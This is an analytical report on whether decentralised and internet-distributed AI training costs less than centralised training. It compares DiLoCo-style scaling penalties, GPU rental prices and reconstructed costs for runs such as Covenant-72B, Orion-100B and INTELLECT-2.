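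The starting figure is reasonable. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their model sizes gives 1.6 for eight replicas, slightly above Epoch AI's figure, while the 2.4-billion-parameter model alone gives 1.36. The extension to 10,000 replicas is much weaker, and Epoch AI itself calls it naive. That number is 1,250 times the largest in the study, so small changes in the exponent greatly change the result. Charles and colleagues' formula gives almost 9 for 10,000 replicas.

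The extra computation needed for each doubling of replicas also seems to grow. In the 2.4-billion-parameter results, going from 1 replica to 2 takes about 6% more computation, going from 2 to 4 takes 8% more, and going from 4 to 8 takes 19% more. Charles and colleagues tried several other formulas, and the best at predicting results they had held back has the number of replicas in an exponent. That formula would give absurdly high losses at 10,000 replicas, so it can't be right either, but it fits the range they measured better than a power law does.

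More recent experiments in *LACCO* (November 2026) support this pattern. They test DiLoCo on a 134-million-parameter model with 30 inner steps. The loss rose from 2.941 with 2 replicas to 2.961 with 4, 3.029 with 8 and 3.143 with 16. By the same conversion, the three successive doublings required about 15%, 61% and 117% more computation.

Sarfi and colleagues trained their 512-million-parameter model with up to 32 workers. The table takes the loss from SparseLoCo's best setting in each case and converts it into an approximate extra-compute factor, using the slope from the DiLoCo study.

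| Inner steps | Method | 8 workers | 16 workers | 32 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | DiLoCo | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 15 | SparseLoCo | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | DiLoCo | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 | SparseLoCo | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 | DiLoCo | 3.9 | 6.5 | 14 |
| 100 | SparseLoCo | 2.7 | 4.2 | 11 |

With 50 inner steps, DiLoCo reached a sixfold penalty at 32 workers, not at Epoch AI's figure of 10,000. These results probably overstate the problem for a serious run. The model was small and trained for only about 2,400 steps, so with 100 inner steps the workers merged their progress 24 times, compared with more than 900 times for INTELLECT-1.

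A run with 10,000 replicas would also have practical problems that the formula leaves out. The replicas share each batch, and Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size grows only with about the cube root of the number of replicas. Going from 8 replicas to 10,000 would multiply the best batch size by about 11, so each replica's share would fall to less than a hundredth of what it was. If every peer still downloaded every other peer's SparseLoCo message, each would download 336 gigabytes per round for a 1-billion-parameter model, so the messages would have to be combined first.

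The sixfold figure is best treated as a guess, because it is too low for small models and nobody has tested a large model with close to that many replicas.

### Larger models and longer gaps

Increasing model size reduces the extra compute more than any other change. Sarfi and colleagues also trained a model with 2 billion parameters, using 16 workers and 50 inner steps. Data parallelism reached a loss of 2.34, SparseLoCo 2.36 and DiLoCo 2.37. The extra-compute factors were therefore about 1.2 for SparseLoCo and 1.3 for DiLoCo, compared with 2.3 and 3.9 for the model a quarter of the size. Rounding makes these estimates uncertain by roughly 10%, which is much smaller than the fall in either factor.

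In Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, eight learners matched data parallelism on text at up to 9 billion parameters, which fits the same trend. A frontier model is hundreds of times larger. If the trend continues to that size, a handful of large sites could train one with almost no penalty, though the four-replica results at 10 billion parameters are a reason for some caution.

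Longer gaps between merges increase the penalty. For a 512-million-parameter model trained using DiLoCo with eight workers, going from 15 to 100 inner steps between merges raised the factor from 1.7 to 3.9. Charles and colleagues varied the number of inner steps from 1 to 300 and found that the loss generally rose with longer gaps, but more slowly for larger models. The exception was synchronising at every step, which gave the worst results of all, so a few inner steps help DiLoCo.

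Douillard, Donchev and colleagues found a similar pattern with two replicas and 100 inner steps. Streaming DiLoCo's loss was 0.05 higher than data parallelism's at 35 million parameters and 0.01 higher at 4 billion. Training on more text also narrowed the gap, which fell from 0.06 after 25 billion tokens to 0.02 after 250 billion for their 1-billion-parameter model with four replicas.

Better ways of merging could lower the penalty further. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) borrowed a technique for combining models fine-tuned for different tasks. In an ordinary average, a few directions of change tend to dominate each layer's update. Their method, IsoLoCo, gives all directions equal strength before taking the outer step. They tested it on a 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 workers, and its lead over DiLoCo grew with the number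 of workers. IsoLoCo narrowed the gap to data parallelism but did not close it.

Some methods shorten training but slightly raise the loss, and making up for that takes more computation. A faster version of IsoLoCo shortens training by about 15% and raises the loss by about 0.45%, which Horoi and colleagues call negligible. At 23% more computation per 1% of loss, offsetting the increase would take about 10% more computation and use up much of the time saved. *LACCO* describes a way to overlap communication with training that stays within 1% of DiLoCo's loss. With four replicas, a 1% difference is equivalent to about 20% more computation. The method could still be worthwhile on a slow link, where waiting for communication would waste more than that.

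### What the penalty does to the price

The more extra compute training needs, the cheaper pooled chips must be for the developer to save money. Under the earlier cost formula, with the worked example's redundancy of 1.2 and relative speed of 0.8, an extra-compute factor of 1.25 means that pooled chips must cost less than 53% of the data-centre price. The limit falls to 44% at a factor of 1.5 and to 11% at a factor of 6.

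The amount of extra computing depends on how many copies of the model train separately, so organisers can limit it by using fewer copies with more chips each. Each copy can use as many chips as its owner can connect at high speed. Twenty peers with 500 chips each would need much less extra computing than 10,000 peers with one chip each, although both groups have the same number of chips.

However, large replicas need clusters of well-connected chips, and the cheapest hardware, such as idle gaming computers, consists of small, separate machines. Pipeline parallelism could join many of these machines into one replica, but they would then have to exchange data throughout each training step, over the slow connections that DiLoCo was designed to use less often.

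## Whether pooled hardware costs less for the same work

Small, separate machines need more computation than a well-connected cluster to produce the same model, so they save money only if they are cheaper to rent. Rental prices show the size of the usual discount. The developers of two runs, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B, also published enough detail to estimate what the computing cost.

### Renting a chip in late 2026

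Most providers rent out NVIDIA's H100, which makes it the easiest chip to compare.

| How the chip is rented | Provider and date | Price per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved block of eight-chip machines | AWS, late 2026 | $5.97 |
| Fast-linked cluster | Together AI, June 2026 | $4.79 |
| Eight chips in one machine | Lambda, late 2026 | $3.99 |
| Single chip | Massed Compute, October 2026 | $2.73 |
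| Single chip, slower version | RunPod's community service, late 2026 | $1.99 |
| Spot | AWS, June 2026 | $3.37 |
| Spot | Azure, June 2026 | $2.27 |

The June prices come from gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour* (2026). The Massed Compute price comes from *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026), and the others from IntuitionLabs.

Customers often pay less than the advertised price to rent an H100. In mid-October the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, but an index of actual deals at specialist AI clouds was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

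Networks that rent out pooled chips tend to compare their prices with those of the most expensive sellers. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), in late 2025 Theta advertised savings of 50–70%, and Akash reported savings of 70–85% relative to AWS. A network that charged $2.74 could advertise a 54% saving over AWS's $5.97, even though any customer could get the same price from an ordinary specialist provider.

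A better test compares the same chips with and without fast links. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for 16 H100s. A cluster with fast links cost $32 an hour at AWS and $38 at Lambda. Renting eight chips from each of two other providers, joined by an ordinary connection, cost $27 an hour, which is 16–29% less. One provider, Hyperbolic, sold chips with and without fast links and charged 26% more for those with them.

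With a discount of 16–29%, the same budget buys 1.2 to 1.4 times as much computation, if nothing else goes wrong. That might be enough for a few large replicas, but thousands of small ones would need much more.

Scattered chips have other advantages for short jobs. Ruan and colleagues note that providers often rent fast clusters only by the week, so someone who needs 48 hours pays for 168, or 3.5 times as much. Clusters can also be hard to find. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2026) cites a study in which requests for eight A100s in a single Google Cloud region often yielded one chip or none. A frontier run lasts months, so a one-week minimum booking adds nothing to its cost.

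Zhang and colleagues also simulated sending work to regions with cheap electricity, which cut the power bill by 13–31% compared with other ways of scheduling the same jobs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that energy makes up at most 6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, so even the largest of these savings would lower the total by less than 2%.

Rental prices changed so much in 2026 that the date of a comparison also matters. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips rented without a contract sold out. The market later showed signs of easing. In November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rental prices for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips by nearly 30%.

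Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is one of the sellers, said in December that rents were still rising for large clusters with fast links and falling for smaller clusters without them (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise as Smaller Cluster Prices* (2026)). If he is right, the discount for loosely connected chips is growing, which would strengthen the case for pooled training.

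### Spot capacity

Spot capacity is cheaper because the provider can take the chips back at short notice. In June 2026 the discount on an H100 was 51% at AWS, 55% at Google and 82% at Azure. Google's spot price was still $4.98 an hour, more than the $3.85 that the specialist provider Nebius charged for an H100 it could not take back at short notice.

Ruan and colleagues write that a spot machine typically lasts only a few hours before the provider reclaims it. Its replacement must download the model before starting work. If each machine lasts four hours and spends the first 40 minutes downloading, only five-sixths of the rent pays for useful work, so a 50% discount is effectively 40%. The loss is larger if the other machines have to wait during the download, as they did whenever a machine joined INTELLECT-1.

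Centralised training can also save money by using spot capacity. The Google spot machines that Ruan and colleagues priced had the same fast links as Google's full-price machines. A company using a training method that tolerates interruptions, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, could rent spot machines in a single data centre and avoid the slow connections between sites.

### How Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B

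Each peer in the Covenant-72B run held a full copy of the model, divided among at least eight B200 chips. In the first 20 minutes of each round, the peer took 30 training steps on its own share of the text. It then compressed its changes and uploaded them to online storage, where every other peer could download them. This way, the peers didn't have to connect to one another directly, and a validator could inspect the changes before any peer used them.

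The validator was necessary because anyone could join, including people who hoped to collect token rewards without doing the work. Covenant AI's checking system, Gauntlet, worked as follows:

1. The validator ran quick checks on every peer, for example to see whether its copy of the model was up to date.
2. It tested some of the peers more closely by measuring how much their changes reduced the loss on a small sample of text.
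3. It ran this test on text that the peer was supposed to have used and on other text. A peer whose changes helped more with the other text had probably copied someone else's work, and received a negative score.
4. It combined the results with each peer's record from earlier rounds, using a rating system designed for multiplayer games.
5. It chose up to 20 peers and rescaled their changes so that no single peer could dominate the average.

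An average of 24.4 peers submitted changes in each round, and the validator used changes from an average of 16.9. Even with spare peers, participation was lower than planned, and the team had to extend the training schedule to train on the intended amount of text.

Exchanging the changes took 70 seconds on average, so the peers spent 20 minutes of every 21 minutes and 10 seconds in the training window. Lidin and colleagues report this as a compute utilisation of 94.5%, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model.

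The peers probably downloaded faster than the 500 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues specify. Their settings imply that each peer's message was about 2 gigabytes. Downloading 17 such messages at that speed would take nine minutes, and utilisation would fall to about 70%.

The chips also ran well below full speed, despite the high utilisation. Each peer processed about 11.8 million tokens in a 20-minute window, which comes to 5.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ in 16-bit arithmetic, so MFU was about 24% during the window and 23% overall. Internet communication doesn't explain most of this shortfall, because the peers trained independently during the window. Some peers may have finished early and waited for the window to end.

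### What kind of model it produced

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two centrally trained models. K2 took about 14% more computation to train than Covenant-72B, and LLaMA-2-70B took about 75% more.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
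| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matched K2 and fell slightly behind LLaMA-2-70B. Its best result, on MMLU, depended heavily on the last 1% of training, when Covenant AI switched from ordinary web text to a richer mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. The MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1 in that phase. Before it, Covenant-72B was behind both other models on that test.

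K2 is therefore the most useful comparison for cost. The two models are about equally good and took similar amounts of computation, so there is no sign that training over the internet wasted a large share of it. Differences in the training data could still hide a moderate loss.

### What Covenant-72B cost

Covenant AI has not published a bill for the run, so the totals here are reconstructions from its settings and from market prices. The running time follows from the batch size:

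1. Each peer processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens in each of 30 steps, or 11.8 million tokens a round.
2. With 16.9 peers contributing, a round covered about 199 million tokens.
3. At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5,500 rounds.
4. At 21 minutes and 10 seconds each, the rounds add up to about 81 days.

That comes to about 32,900 peer-hours. In *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz puts the price of renting a machine with eight B200s at about $50 an hour in mid-2026, so the run would cost about $1.6 million. Cruz works for Macrocosmos, which runs a rival training project, but his price is plausible. The investor Tomasz Tunguz cites an index that put a single B200 at $4.95 an hour in late April, or about $40 for eight.

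Several of these assumptions could reasonably be different:

| Peers counted | Running time | Price per peer-hour | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.9 contributing | 81 days | $50 | $1.6 million |
| 24.4 active | 81 days | $50 | $2.4 million |
| 24.4 active | 91 days | $50 | $2.7 million |
| 24.4 active | 180 days | $50 | $5.3 million |
| 16.9 contributing | 81 days | $18.50 | $0.6 million |

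Counting all active peers is fairer if the rejected ones did real work, because their owners still paid for the chips, but it overstates the cost if many of them were copying, which takes little computing.

The figure of 91 days comes from the number of rounds. Lidin and colleagues label the finished model as step 6,190, about 12% more steps than the batch size implies. The token count is an estimate. According to Covenant AI's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, the company could not measure exactly how much text each peer processed, and it lowered its estimates to allow for failed uploads.

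The run took about 180 calendar days, much longer than 81 or 91. It started on 12 September 2025, and Covenant AI finished the model the following March. The problems Covenant AI mentions include validators running out of memory and peers falling out of sync with the shared model. If the owners of the active peers had to rent their machines throughout the six months, the bill would have been about $5.3 million, but they may have used the chips for other work during gaps in the run.

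The lowest figure uses the price at the end of the run instead of the mid-2026 price. According to Tunguz, a B200 cost $2.31 an hour in early March 2026, before prices more than doubled in six weeks. Peers renting at that rate would have paid about $18.50 an hour for eight chips.

All of these figures leave out the validators' hardware, the online storage and Covenant AI's staff.

### How Orion-100B works

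Because Macrocosmos's IOTA system uses pipeline parallelism, each participant needs only one chip instead of an expensive machine that can hold the whole model.

For Orion-100B, Macrocosmos divided a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages and gave each stage to three NVIDIA A100s, an older data-centre chip. The 48 chips were in five US data centres. Whenever a chip finished its part of the calculation, it sent the result over the internet to one of the three chips that held the next stage. The software kept choosing new routes, so a slow or broken chip didn't block the whole pipeline.

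Each of these results would normally take up 140.6 megabytes, and a typical chip in the run would have needed 1.3 seconds to upload it. Macrocosmos compressed each result 64-fold to 2.2 megabytes, which cut the upload time to about a fiftieth of a second. The chips also kept calculating while they sent data.

About every ten training steps, the three chips in each stage merged their progress, as in DiLoCo. All 16 stages did this at the same time, and each chip sent only its own part of the model. The system trained for 100 minutes and then synchronised for 22, so compute utilisation was 81.8%. Cruz suggests merging every 100 steps instead to raise utilisation to 97.8%, and expects no drop in quality. In experiments with DiLoCo, however, longer gaps between merges usually raised the loss.

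Orion-100B averaged an MFU of 30.8% while it was training. Cruz estimates that this is about 65% of the speed the same chips would reach in one data centre, which implies an MFU of about 47% there. During six hours when no machines joined or left, training ran at 82% of data-centre speed.

This is a good result for pipeline parallelism over the internet, but the run was only a demonstration. Because of the cost, Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the text used for Covenant-72B. At Orion's average speed, 48 chips would have needed nearly five years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on. The run was also too short to show whether heavy compression would harm a fully trained model.

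Orion-100B also wasn't decentralised in the usual sense, because Macrocosmos rented all the chips itself and they were identical. Macrocosmos plans to move on to mixed hardware, then spot machines, then open participation and finally home computers. Each step should lower the price of a chip-hour but could also slow training.

### Whether Orion-100B was cheaper

Hardware that runs at 65% of a data centre's speed takes about 1.54 times as many hours (1 ÷ 0.65) to do the same job, so it saves money only if its hourly price is more than 35% lower. Counting the time Orion-100B spent synchronising reduces the speed to about 53% of a data centre's and raises the break-even discount to about 47%.

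Macrocosmos paid as little as $1.25 an hour for each A100. At 65% of data-centre speed, that is equivalent to $1.92 an hour in a data centre, or $2.35 when synchronisation is included.

Mills lists single A100s at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour in October 2026, so Macrocosmos's chips were less than 10% cheaper than others on the market. A developer would pay extra for a cluster with fast links. If the premium were 26%, as Hyperbolic charged for H100s, an A100 in a cluster would cost about $1.74 an hour. Orion-100B would then cost about 10% more than a centralised run before counting synchronisation, and 35% more with it included.

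Spot machines could change this. Cruz says they cost up to 90% less than reserved ones, though none of the H100 discounts in the June list was that large. If Macrocosmos got its A100s for half the price and kept the same speed, Orion-100B would cost about a third less than the cluster. But interruptions would probably slow the training, and the centralised developer could rent spot machines too.

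Macrocosmos advertises a different saving, a "2.5× lower entry cost" than Covenant-72B. This is the ratio of the hourly price of one Covenant peer, $50, to that of 16 A100s, $20. The two are compared because each holds one full copy of a model. But the Covenant peer also does more work per hour. Before synchronisation, it performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The 16 A100s perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ based on their MFU, or 1.8 × 10¹⁵ based on the 9,000 tokens per second that Cruz reports for the whole system. The Covenant peer is therefore 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast for 2.5 times the price, so both systems deliver about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

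The lower hourly price makes it easier to join Orion-100B's training, even though it doesn't make the training cheaper overall. A student can afford to rent one A100 for $1.25 an hour, but not eight B200s.

### Comparison with a centralised run

The ranges that Denain and Wu of Epoch AI use for MFU (15–35%) and price ($1.50–$3.00 an hour) give an estimate for conventional training. With the lowest MFU and the highest price, a dollar spent on an H100, which peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, buys

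10¹⁵ × 0.15 × 3,600 ÷ 3.00 = 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

With the highest MFU and the lowest price, a dollar buys 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the top of the range. Covenant-72B and Orion-100B got 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which is in the lower half. The two runs were therefore not wildly expensive, but there is no sign of a large saving.

The range is wide mainly because it mixes different prices. If its peers had paid the low B200 price of early March 2026, Covenant-72B would be near the top of the range, at almost 8 × 10¹⁷, but a centralised developer could have rented B200s at that price too. Comparing both developers on the same chip at the same price removes this problem.

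| Run | Chip and hourly price | Overall MFU | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, contributing peers | B200, $6.25 | 23% | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Covenant-72B, all active peers | B200, $6.25 | 16% | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Centralised | B200, $6.25 | 30–50% | 3.9–6.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Orion-100B | A100, $1.25 | 25% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Centralised | A100, $1.25 | 47% | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The figures for the two decentralised projects include synchronisation. The MFU for the centralised B200 run is the range Epoch AI considers typical of large runs, and the MFU for the centralised A100 run corresponds to the speed implied by Cruz's own comparison.

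On these terms, the centralised developer gets 1.3 to 2.2 times as much computation per dollar as Covenant-72B's contributing peers, and 1.9 times as much as Orion-100B. A 26% premium for fast networking would narrow these gaps but not close them. The centralised B200 run would still get 3.1 to 5.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and the A100 run would get 3.4 × 10¹⁷.

Covenant-72B comes close to breaking even at the bottom of that range. Better software could help, because most of its shortfall arose inside the peers' own machines. But the table doesn't account for the lower quality that comes from merging rarely. Applying the extra-compute factor of 1.2 from SparseLoCo's 2-billion-parameter test would reduce Covenant-72B's useful FLOP per dollar from 2.9 to 2.4 × 10¹⁷, although the penalty is probably smaller at 72 billion parameters.

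Neither project tested whether idle hardware costs less, because both used data-centre chips. A run on gaming computers could have quite different costs. Macrocosmos has a system for such runs, Train at Home, but Cruz says it needs more work before it can train large models with acceptable speed and results.

### Teutonic-I and the cost of losing

The cost of Teutonic-I, the 8.6-billion-parameter model from Bittensor's former Templar subnet, is much harder to reconstruct because miners produced it in a contest and each decided how to train.

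After a miner submitted a new model, known as the challenger, the subnet's software chose passages of text and compared the challenger's loss on each one with that of the current best version, known as the king. It resampled the differences 10,000 times to estimate how much of the average difference might be luck. The challenger became king only if a cautious estimate of its lead was above a set threshold, normally 0.0015.

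This method avoids most of the difficulties of training over the internet. Miners don't have to exchange gradients or wait for one another, so they can use any hardware and any connection. The validator only has to check whether the result is better, not how the miners produced it.

This approach duplicates effort. It took 2,163 duels to produce 203 wins, or almost 11 attempts for each success. Dendrite Holdings names the 191st king as the best version, so the later winners didn't improve the final result.

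Suppose each attempt used $100 worth of computing. The winners would have spent $20,300 and all the challengers together $216,300. Counting only the training that went into the final model would understate the cost by a factor of more than ten.

The total should include the computing used by losing attempts because the contest could not have produced the winners without it. Nobody knew beforehand which attempts would succeed, and miners will keep entering only if they expect the rewards for winning to cover the cost of their losing attempts as well. The true factor could be lower than ten if the losing attempts were mostly short or careless, or higher if miners trained many versions that they never submitted.

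Conventional developers also run experiments that fail, so a fair comparison would be between the contest's full cost and a company's spending on R&D compute for a similar model. Dendrite Holdings has not reported what hardware the miners used or how long they trained, so nobody outside the contest can make that comparison.

### The missing accounts

In their survey, Allen and colleagues found the same gap across the field. They write that decentralised training projects "do not typically report total cost metrics" for computing and communication. Developers have concentrated on showing that such training is possible. Allen and colleagues also note that it is still unclear how efficient the Covenant-72B run was compared with training in a single data centre.

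According to the survey, favourable measurements "could be a major selling point for the industry". Most of the people who wrote it work at universities, but several work at companies that build blockchain software. The survey also cautions that the usual measure, dollars per GPU-hour, can mislead. A customer needs to know how much training a dollar buys, and a cheap chip that spends half its time waiting may be a bad deal.

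The cost of experiments is another large omission. Before Orion-100B, Macrocosmos ran more than 700 tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and processed almost 15 trillion tokens. That is about 1.35 × 10²³ FLOP, or 200 times as much computation as Orion-100B itself. At 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the tests would have cost about $450,000, compared with roughly $2,900 for the two-day run. Much of this work went into developing the system and won't need repeating for every model, but it still has to be paid for.

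Cottier and colleagues' estimates for centralised training are also incomplete, because they leave out the cost of acquiring data and of data-centre infrastructure beyond the training cluster. Rental prices should cover most of the infrastructure cost, because the provider has to recover what it spends on buildings and power supply. Both kinds of training need data, so leaving out its cost makes little difference to which is cheaper.

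## Whether reinforcement learning is cheaper to distribute

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which machines can do without exchanging data with one another. Chips in different locations are therefore much better suited to this stage than to pretraining.

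### How reinforcement learning works

Each step of reinforcement learning has three stages:

1. The current model writes several attempts at each of a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems.
2. Software scores the attempts, for example by checking the final answer or running the model's code against tests.
3. A group of training chips, the trainer, adjusts the weights so that the better attempts become more likely. The next step uses the new weights.

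GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

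Producing attempts usually takes longer than updating the weights, because the model writes one token at a time and the chips must reread its weights from memory for each one. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that producing attempts took up to 73% of the time in each step in its tests.

A batch of 4,096 finished attempts, each 10,000 tokens long, takes up only about 160 megabytes at four bytes per token. The new weights are much larger, and every machine that produces attempts needs a copy. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Ruan and colleagues calculate that sending the weights takes 1.3 seconds inside a fast cluster and 128 seconds over a 1-gigabit link. Producing a batch of attempts took only 45 seconds in their example, so with the slower link the chips would be idle most of the time.

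### Using outdated weights

Asynchronous reinforcement learning reduces this wait by letting the other machines produce the next batch of attempts with old weights while the trainer uses the previous batch to calculate new ones. The machines can also keep working while the new weights travel over the network.

Developers also use this method inside ordinary clusters. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went through two stages of reinforcement learning, the first asynchronous and the second synchronous.

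It is less clear how old the weights can be before the model's performance drops. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with weights up to four steps old, and its scores during training rose as fast as with synchronous training. Ruan and colleagues had worse results with a 4-billion-parameter model. With weights one step old, it solved 73% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition when allowed 16 tries at each. The figure fell to 67% with a limit of two steps and 63% with a limit of four. The competition has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to two or three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the score fell by less than two percentage points.

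### Spot chips in one cloud

RLBoost uses spot capacity to produce attempts. Wu and colleagues kept the trainer on reserved machines with eight H100s each and added spot machines with two H100s each. When the provider reclaimed a spot machine, another machine continued its unfinished attempts from the last token. The trainer also produced some attempts itself at the start of each step, so it spent less time waiting.

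The RLBoost experiments trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using a recorded pattern of spot availability to decide when machines joined and left. The comparison was with veRL, an existing system, which ran only on the reserved machines. RLBoost kept training synchronous, and the paper plots progress for only one model, which learned at about the same rate under both systems.

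Wu and colleagues assumed that spot chips cost 75% less than reserved ones. The table's last two columns give estimates of the results at smaller discounts, based on the number of spot chips implied by the paper's figures.

| Model size | Speed compared with veRL | Training per dollar, 75% discount | 50% discount | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.66× | +34% | +13% | −14% |
| 14 billion | 1.97× | +49% | +21% | −13% |
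| 32 billion | 1.51× | +28% | +12% | −12% |

RLBoost therefore saves money only because spot chips are cheaper. Wu and colleagues put the break-even discount at about 30%. Their 75% discount comes from comparing spot chips at $2.66 an hour with reserved ones at $10.47, an average of list prices at Amazon and Google. Specialist providers rent out H100s without the risk of interruption for much less than $10.47. In June 2026, the spot discounts at Amazon and Google were only a little over 50%. That is close to the middle case in the table, where the same training costs 10–17% less.

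A single customer can get this saving by renting both the reserved and the spot machines from one cloud provider, without pooling hardware from many owners.

### Why spot chips stand idle

Spot chips save less if they sit idle while the trainer updates the weights. Lai, An and colleagues (2026), in *SPOTLIGHT*, measured this in a 20-billion-parameter image-generation model, using four reserved H100s for training and up to 12 spot chips to produce images. The spot chips were idle for 47% of each step. At a spot price of $2.87 an hour, a chip that works 53% of the time costs $5.42 per hour of useful work, so its discount from the reserved price of $10.08 shrinks from 72% to 46%.

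Language models largely avoid this waste because their attempts vary in length, so the trainer can start on the short ones while the spot chips are still generating the long ones. An image model takes a fixed number of steps per picture, so all its attempts finish at nearly the same time.

An image model starts each picture from random noise, and some starting points lead to better pictures than others. While the trainer is busy, Spotlight uses the idle spot chips to test many starting points with the old weights. It keeps those with the highest and lowest scores for the next step, because the model learns more from attempts that differ widely in quality.

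With the same mix of reserved and spot chips, RLBoost cost 1.35 to 2.22 times as much as Spotlight to reach a given image quality. Systems that used only reserved chips cost 1.92 to 6.39 times as much as Spotlight. Much of Spotlight's saving came from better training examples, which cut the number of steps by up to a factor of four compared with RLBoost.

### AuroraRL and chips from several providers

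RLBoost's spot machines had 50-gigabit connections to the trainer. Ruan and colleagues designed AuroraRL for much slower links, so that a developer can rent chips from several providers in different places. They found that only about 1–3% of a model's weights change in a typical step of reinforcement learning, because many adjustments are so small that they disappear when the trainer rounds the weights to 16 bits. AuroraRL sends only the weights that have changed, which shrinks each update for an 8-billion-parameter model from 15.6 gigabytes to about 200 megabytes. Every machine still ends up with exactly the same weights as the trainer.

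In the main tests, H100s in the US trained the model while A100s in Canada produced the attempts, connected by a link of 0.5 to 1 gigabit per second. AuroraRL processed 2.4 to 9.5 times as many tokens per second as a system that sent all the weights over the same link at every step. It was 1–9% slower than an estimate for the same run in a single data centre.

Distance and mixed hardware also caused only moderate losses. Spreading four A100s over four countries instead of one reduced speed by 14%. When Ruan and colleagues mixed A100s with slower L40s, dividing the work in proportion to each chip's speed raised total speed by 26–35% over equal shares.

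The cost comparison used commercial rental prices:

| Model size | Scattered chips, per hour | Fast cluster, per hour | Tokens per dollar compared with cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | $15.88 | $19.92 | 1.21× |
| 14 billion | $23.82 | $39.84 | 1.59× |

For the smaller model, the cluster cost 25% more and was about 4% faster. The price difference nearly matches Hyperbolic's 26% premium for fast links, so AuroraRL saves money mainly by avoiding that premium.

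The larger saving on the 14-billion-parameter model comes mostly from providers renting out H100s in blocks of eight. The scattered chips did the work of 12 H100s, so Ruan and colleagues charged the centralised run for 16. If a developer could rent exactly 12 at the same hourly rate, AuroraRL's advantage would fall from 1.59 times to about 1.19 times. A large company that needs thousands of chips would waste very little by rounding up to the next eight.

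AuroraRL is closer to decentralised training than RLBoost is, because its chips can belong to several providers. But a single customer rents them all at market prices, and the trainer stays in one place. The results show how much a developer can save by doing without fast links, but not whether using idle machines from many owners would be cheaper still.

### INTELLECT-2

In spring 2025, Prime Intellect tested reinforcement learning on machines belonging to many different owners. To make INTELLECT-2, it started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained to reason, and trained it further on mathematics and programming problems. The company updated the model on its own trusted cluster, while anyone with suitable hardware could join to generate attempts at the problems. Epoch AI counts more than 800 participating machines.

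The new weights totalled 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to reach all the machines. A full batch of checked attempts was ready 22 to 29 minutes later. Since a training step took about 21 or 22 minutes, the attempts arrived roughly two steps after the trainer produced the weights used to generate them. The company allowed for this delay, and the trainer's chips were rarely idle.

Participants might have cheated by using a smaller model or stopping their answers early. To prevent this, each machine recorded a fingerprint of its calculations every 32 tokens. A trusted validator could then repeat the calculations on the finished text and compare the results. Validation was up to 100 times faster than generating the attempts, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. Recording the fingerprints slowed the participants by only about 1%. The software also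 chose each machine's tasks, so that nobody could pick the easy ones.

The run used 4 to 4.5 times as much computation to produce attempts as to train on them, partly because the company discarded tasks on which the attempts had all succeeded or all failed, and kept producing attempts until it had a full batch of useful ones. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the ratio to rise as models take on harder tasks and succeed less often.

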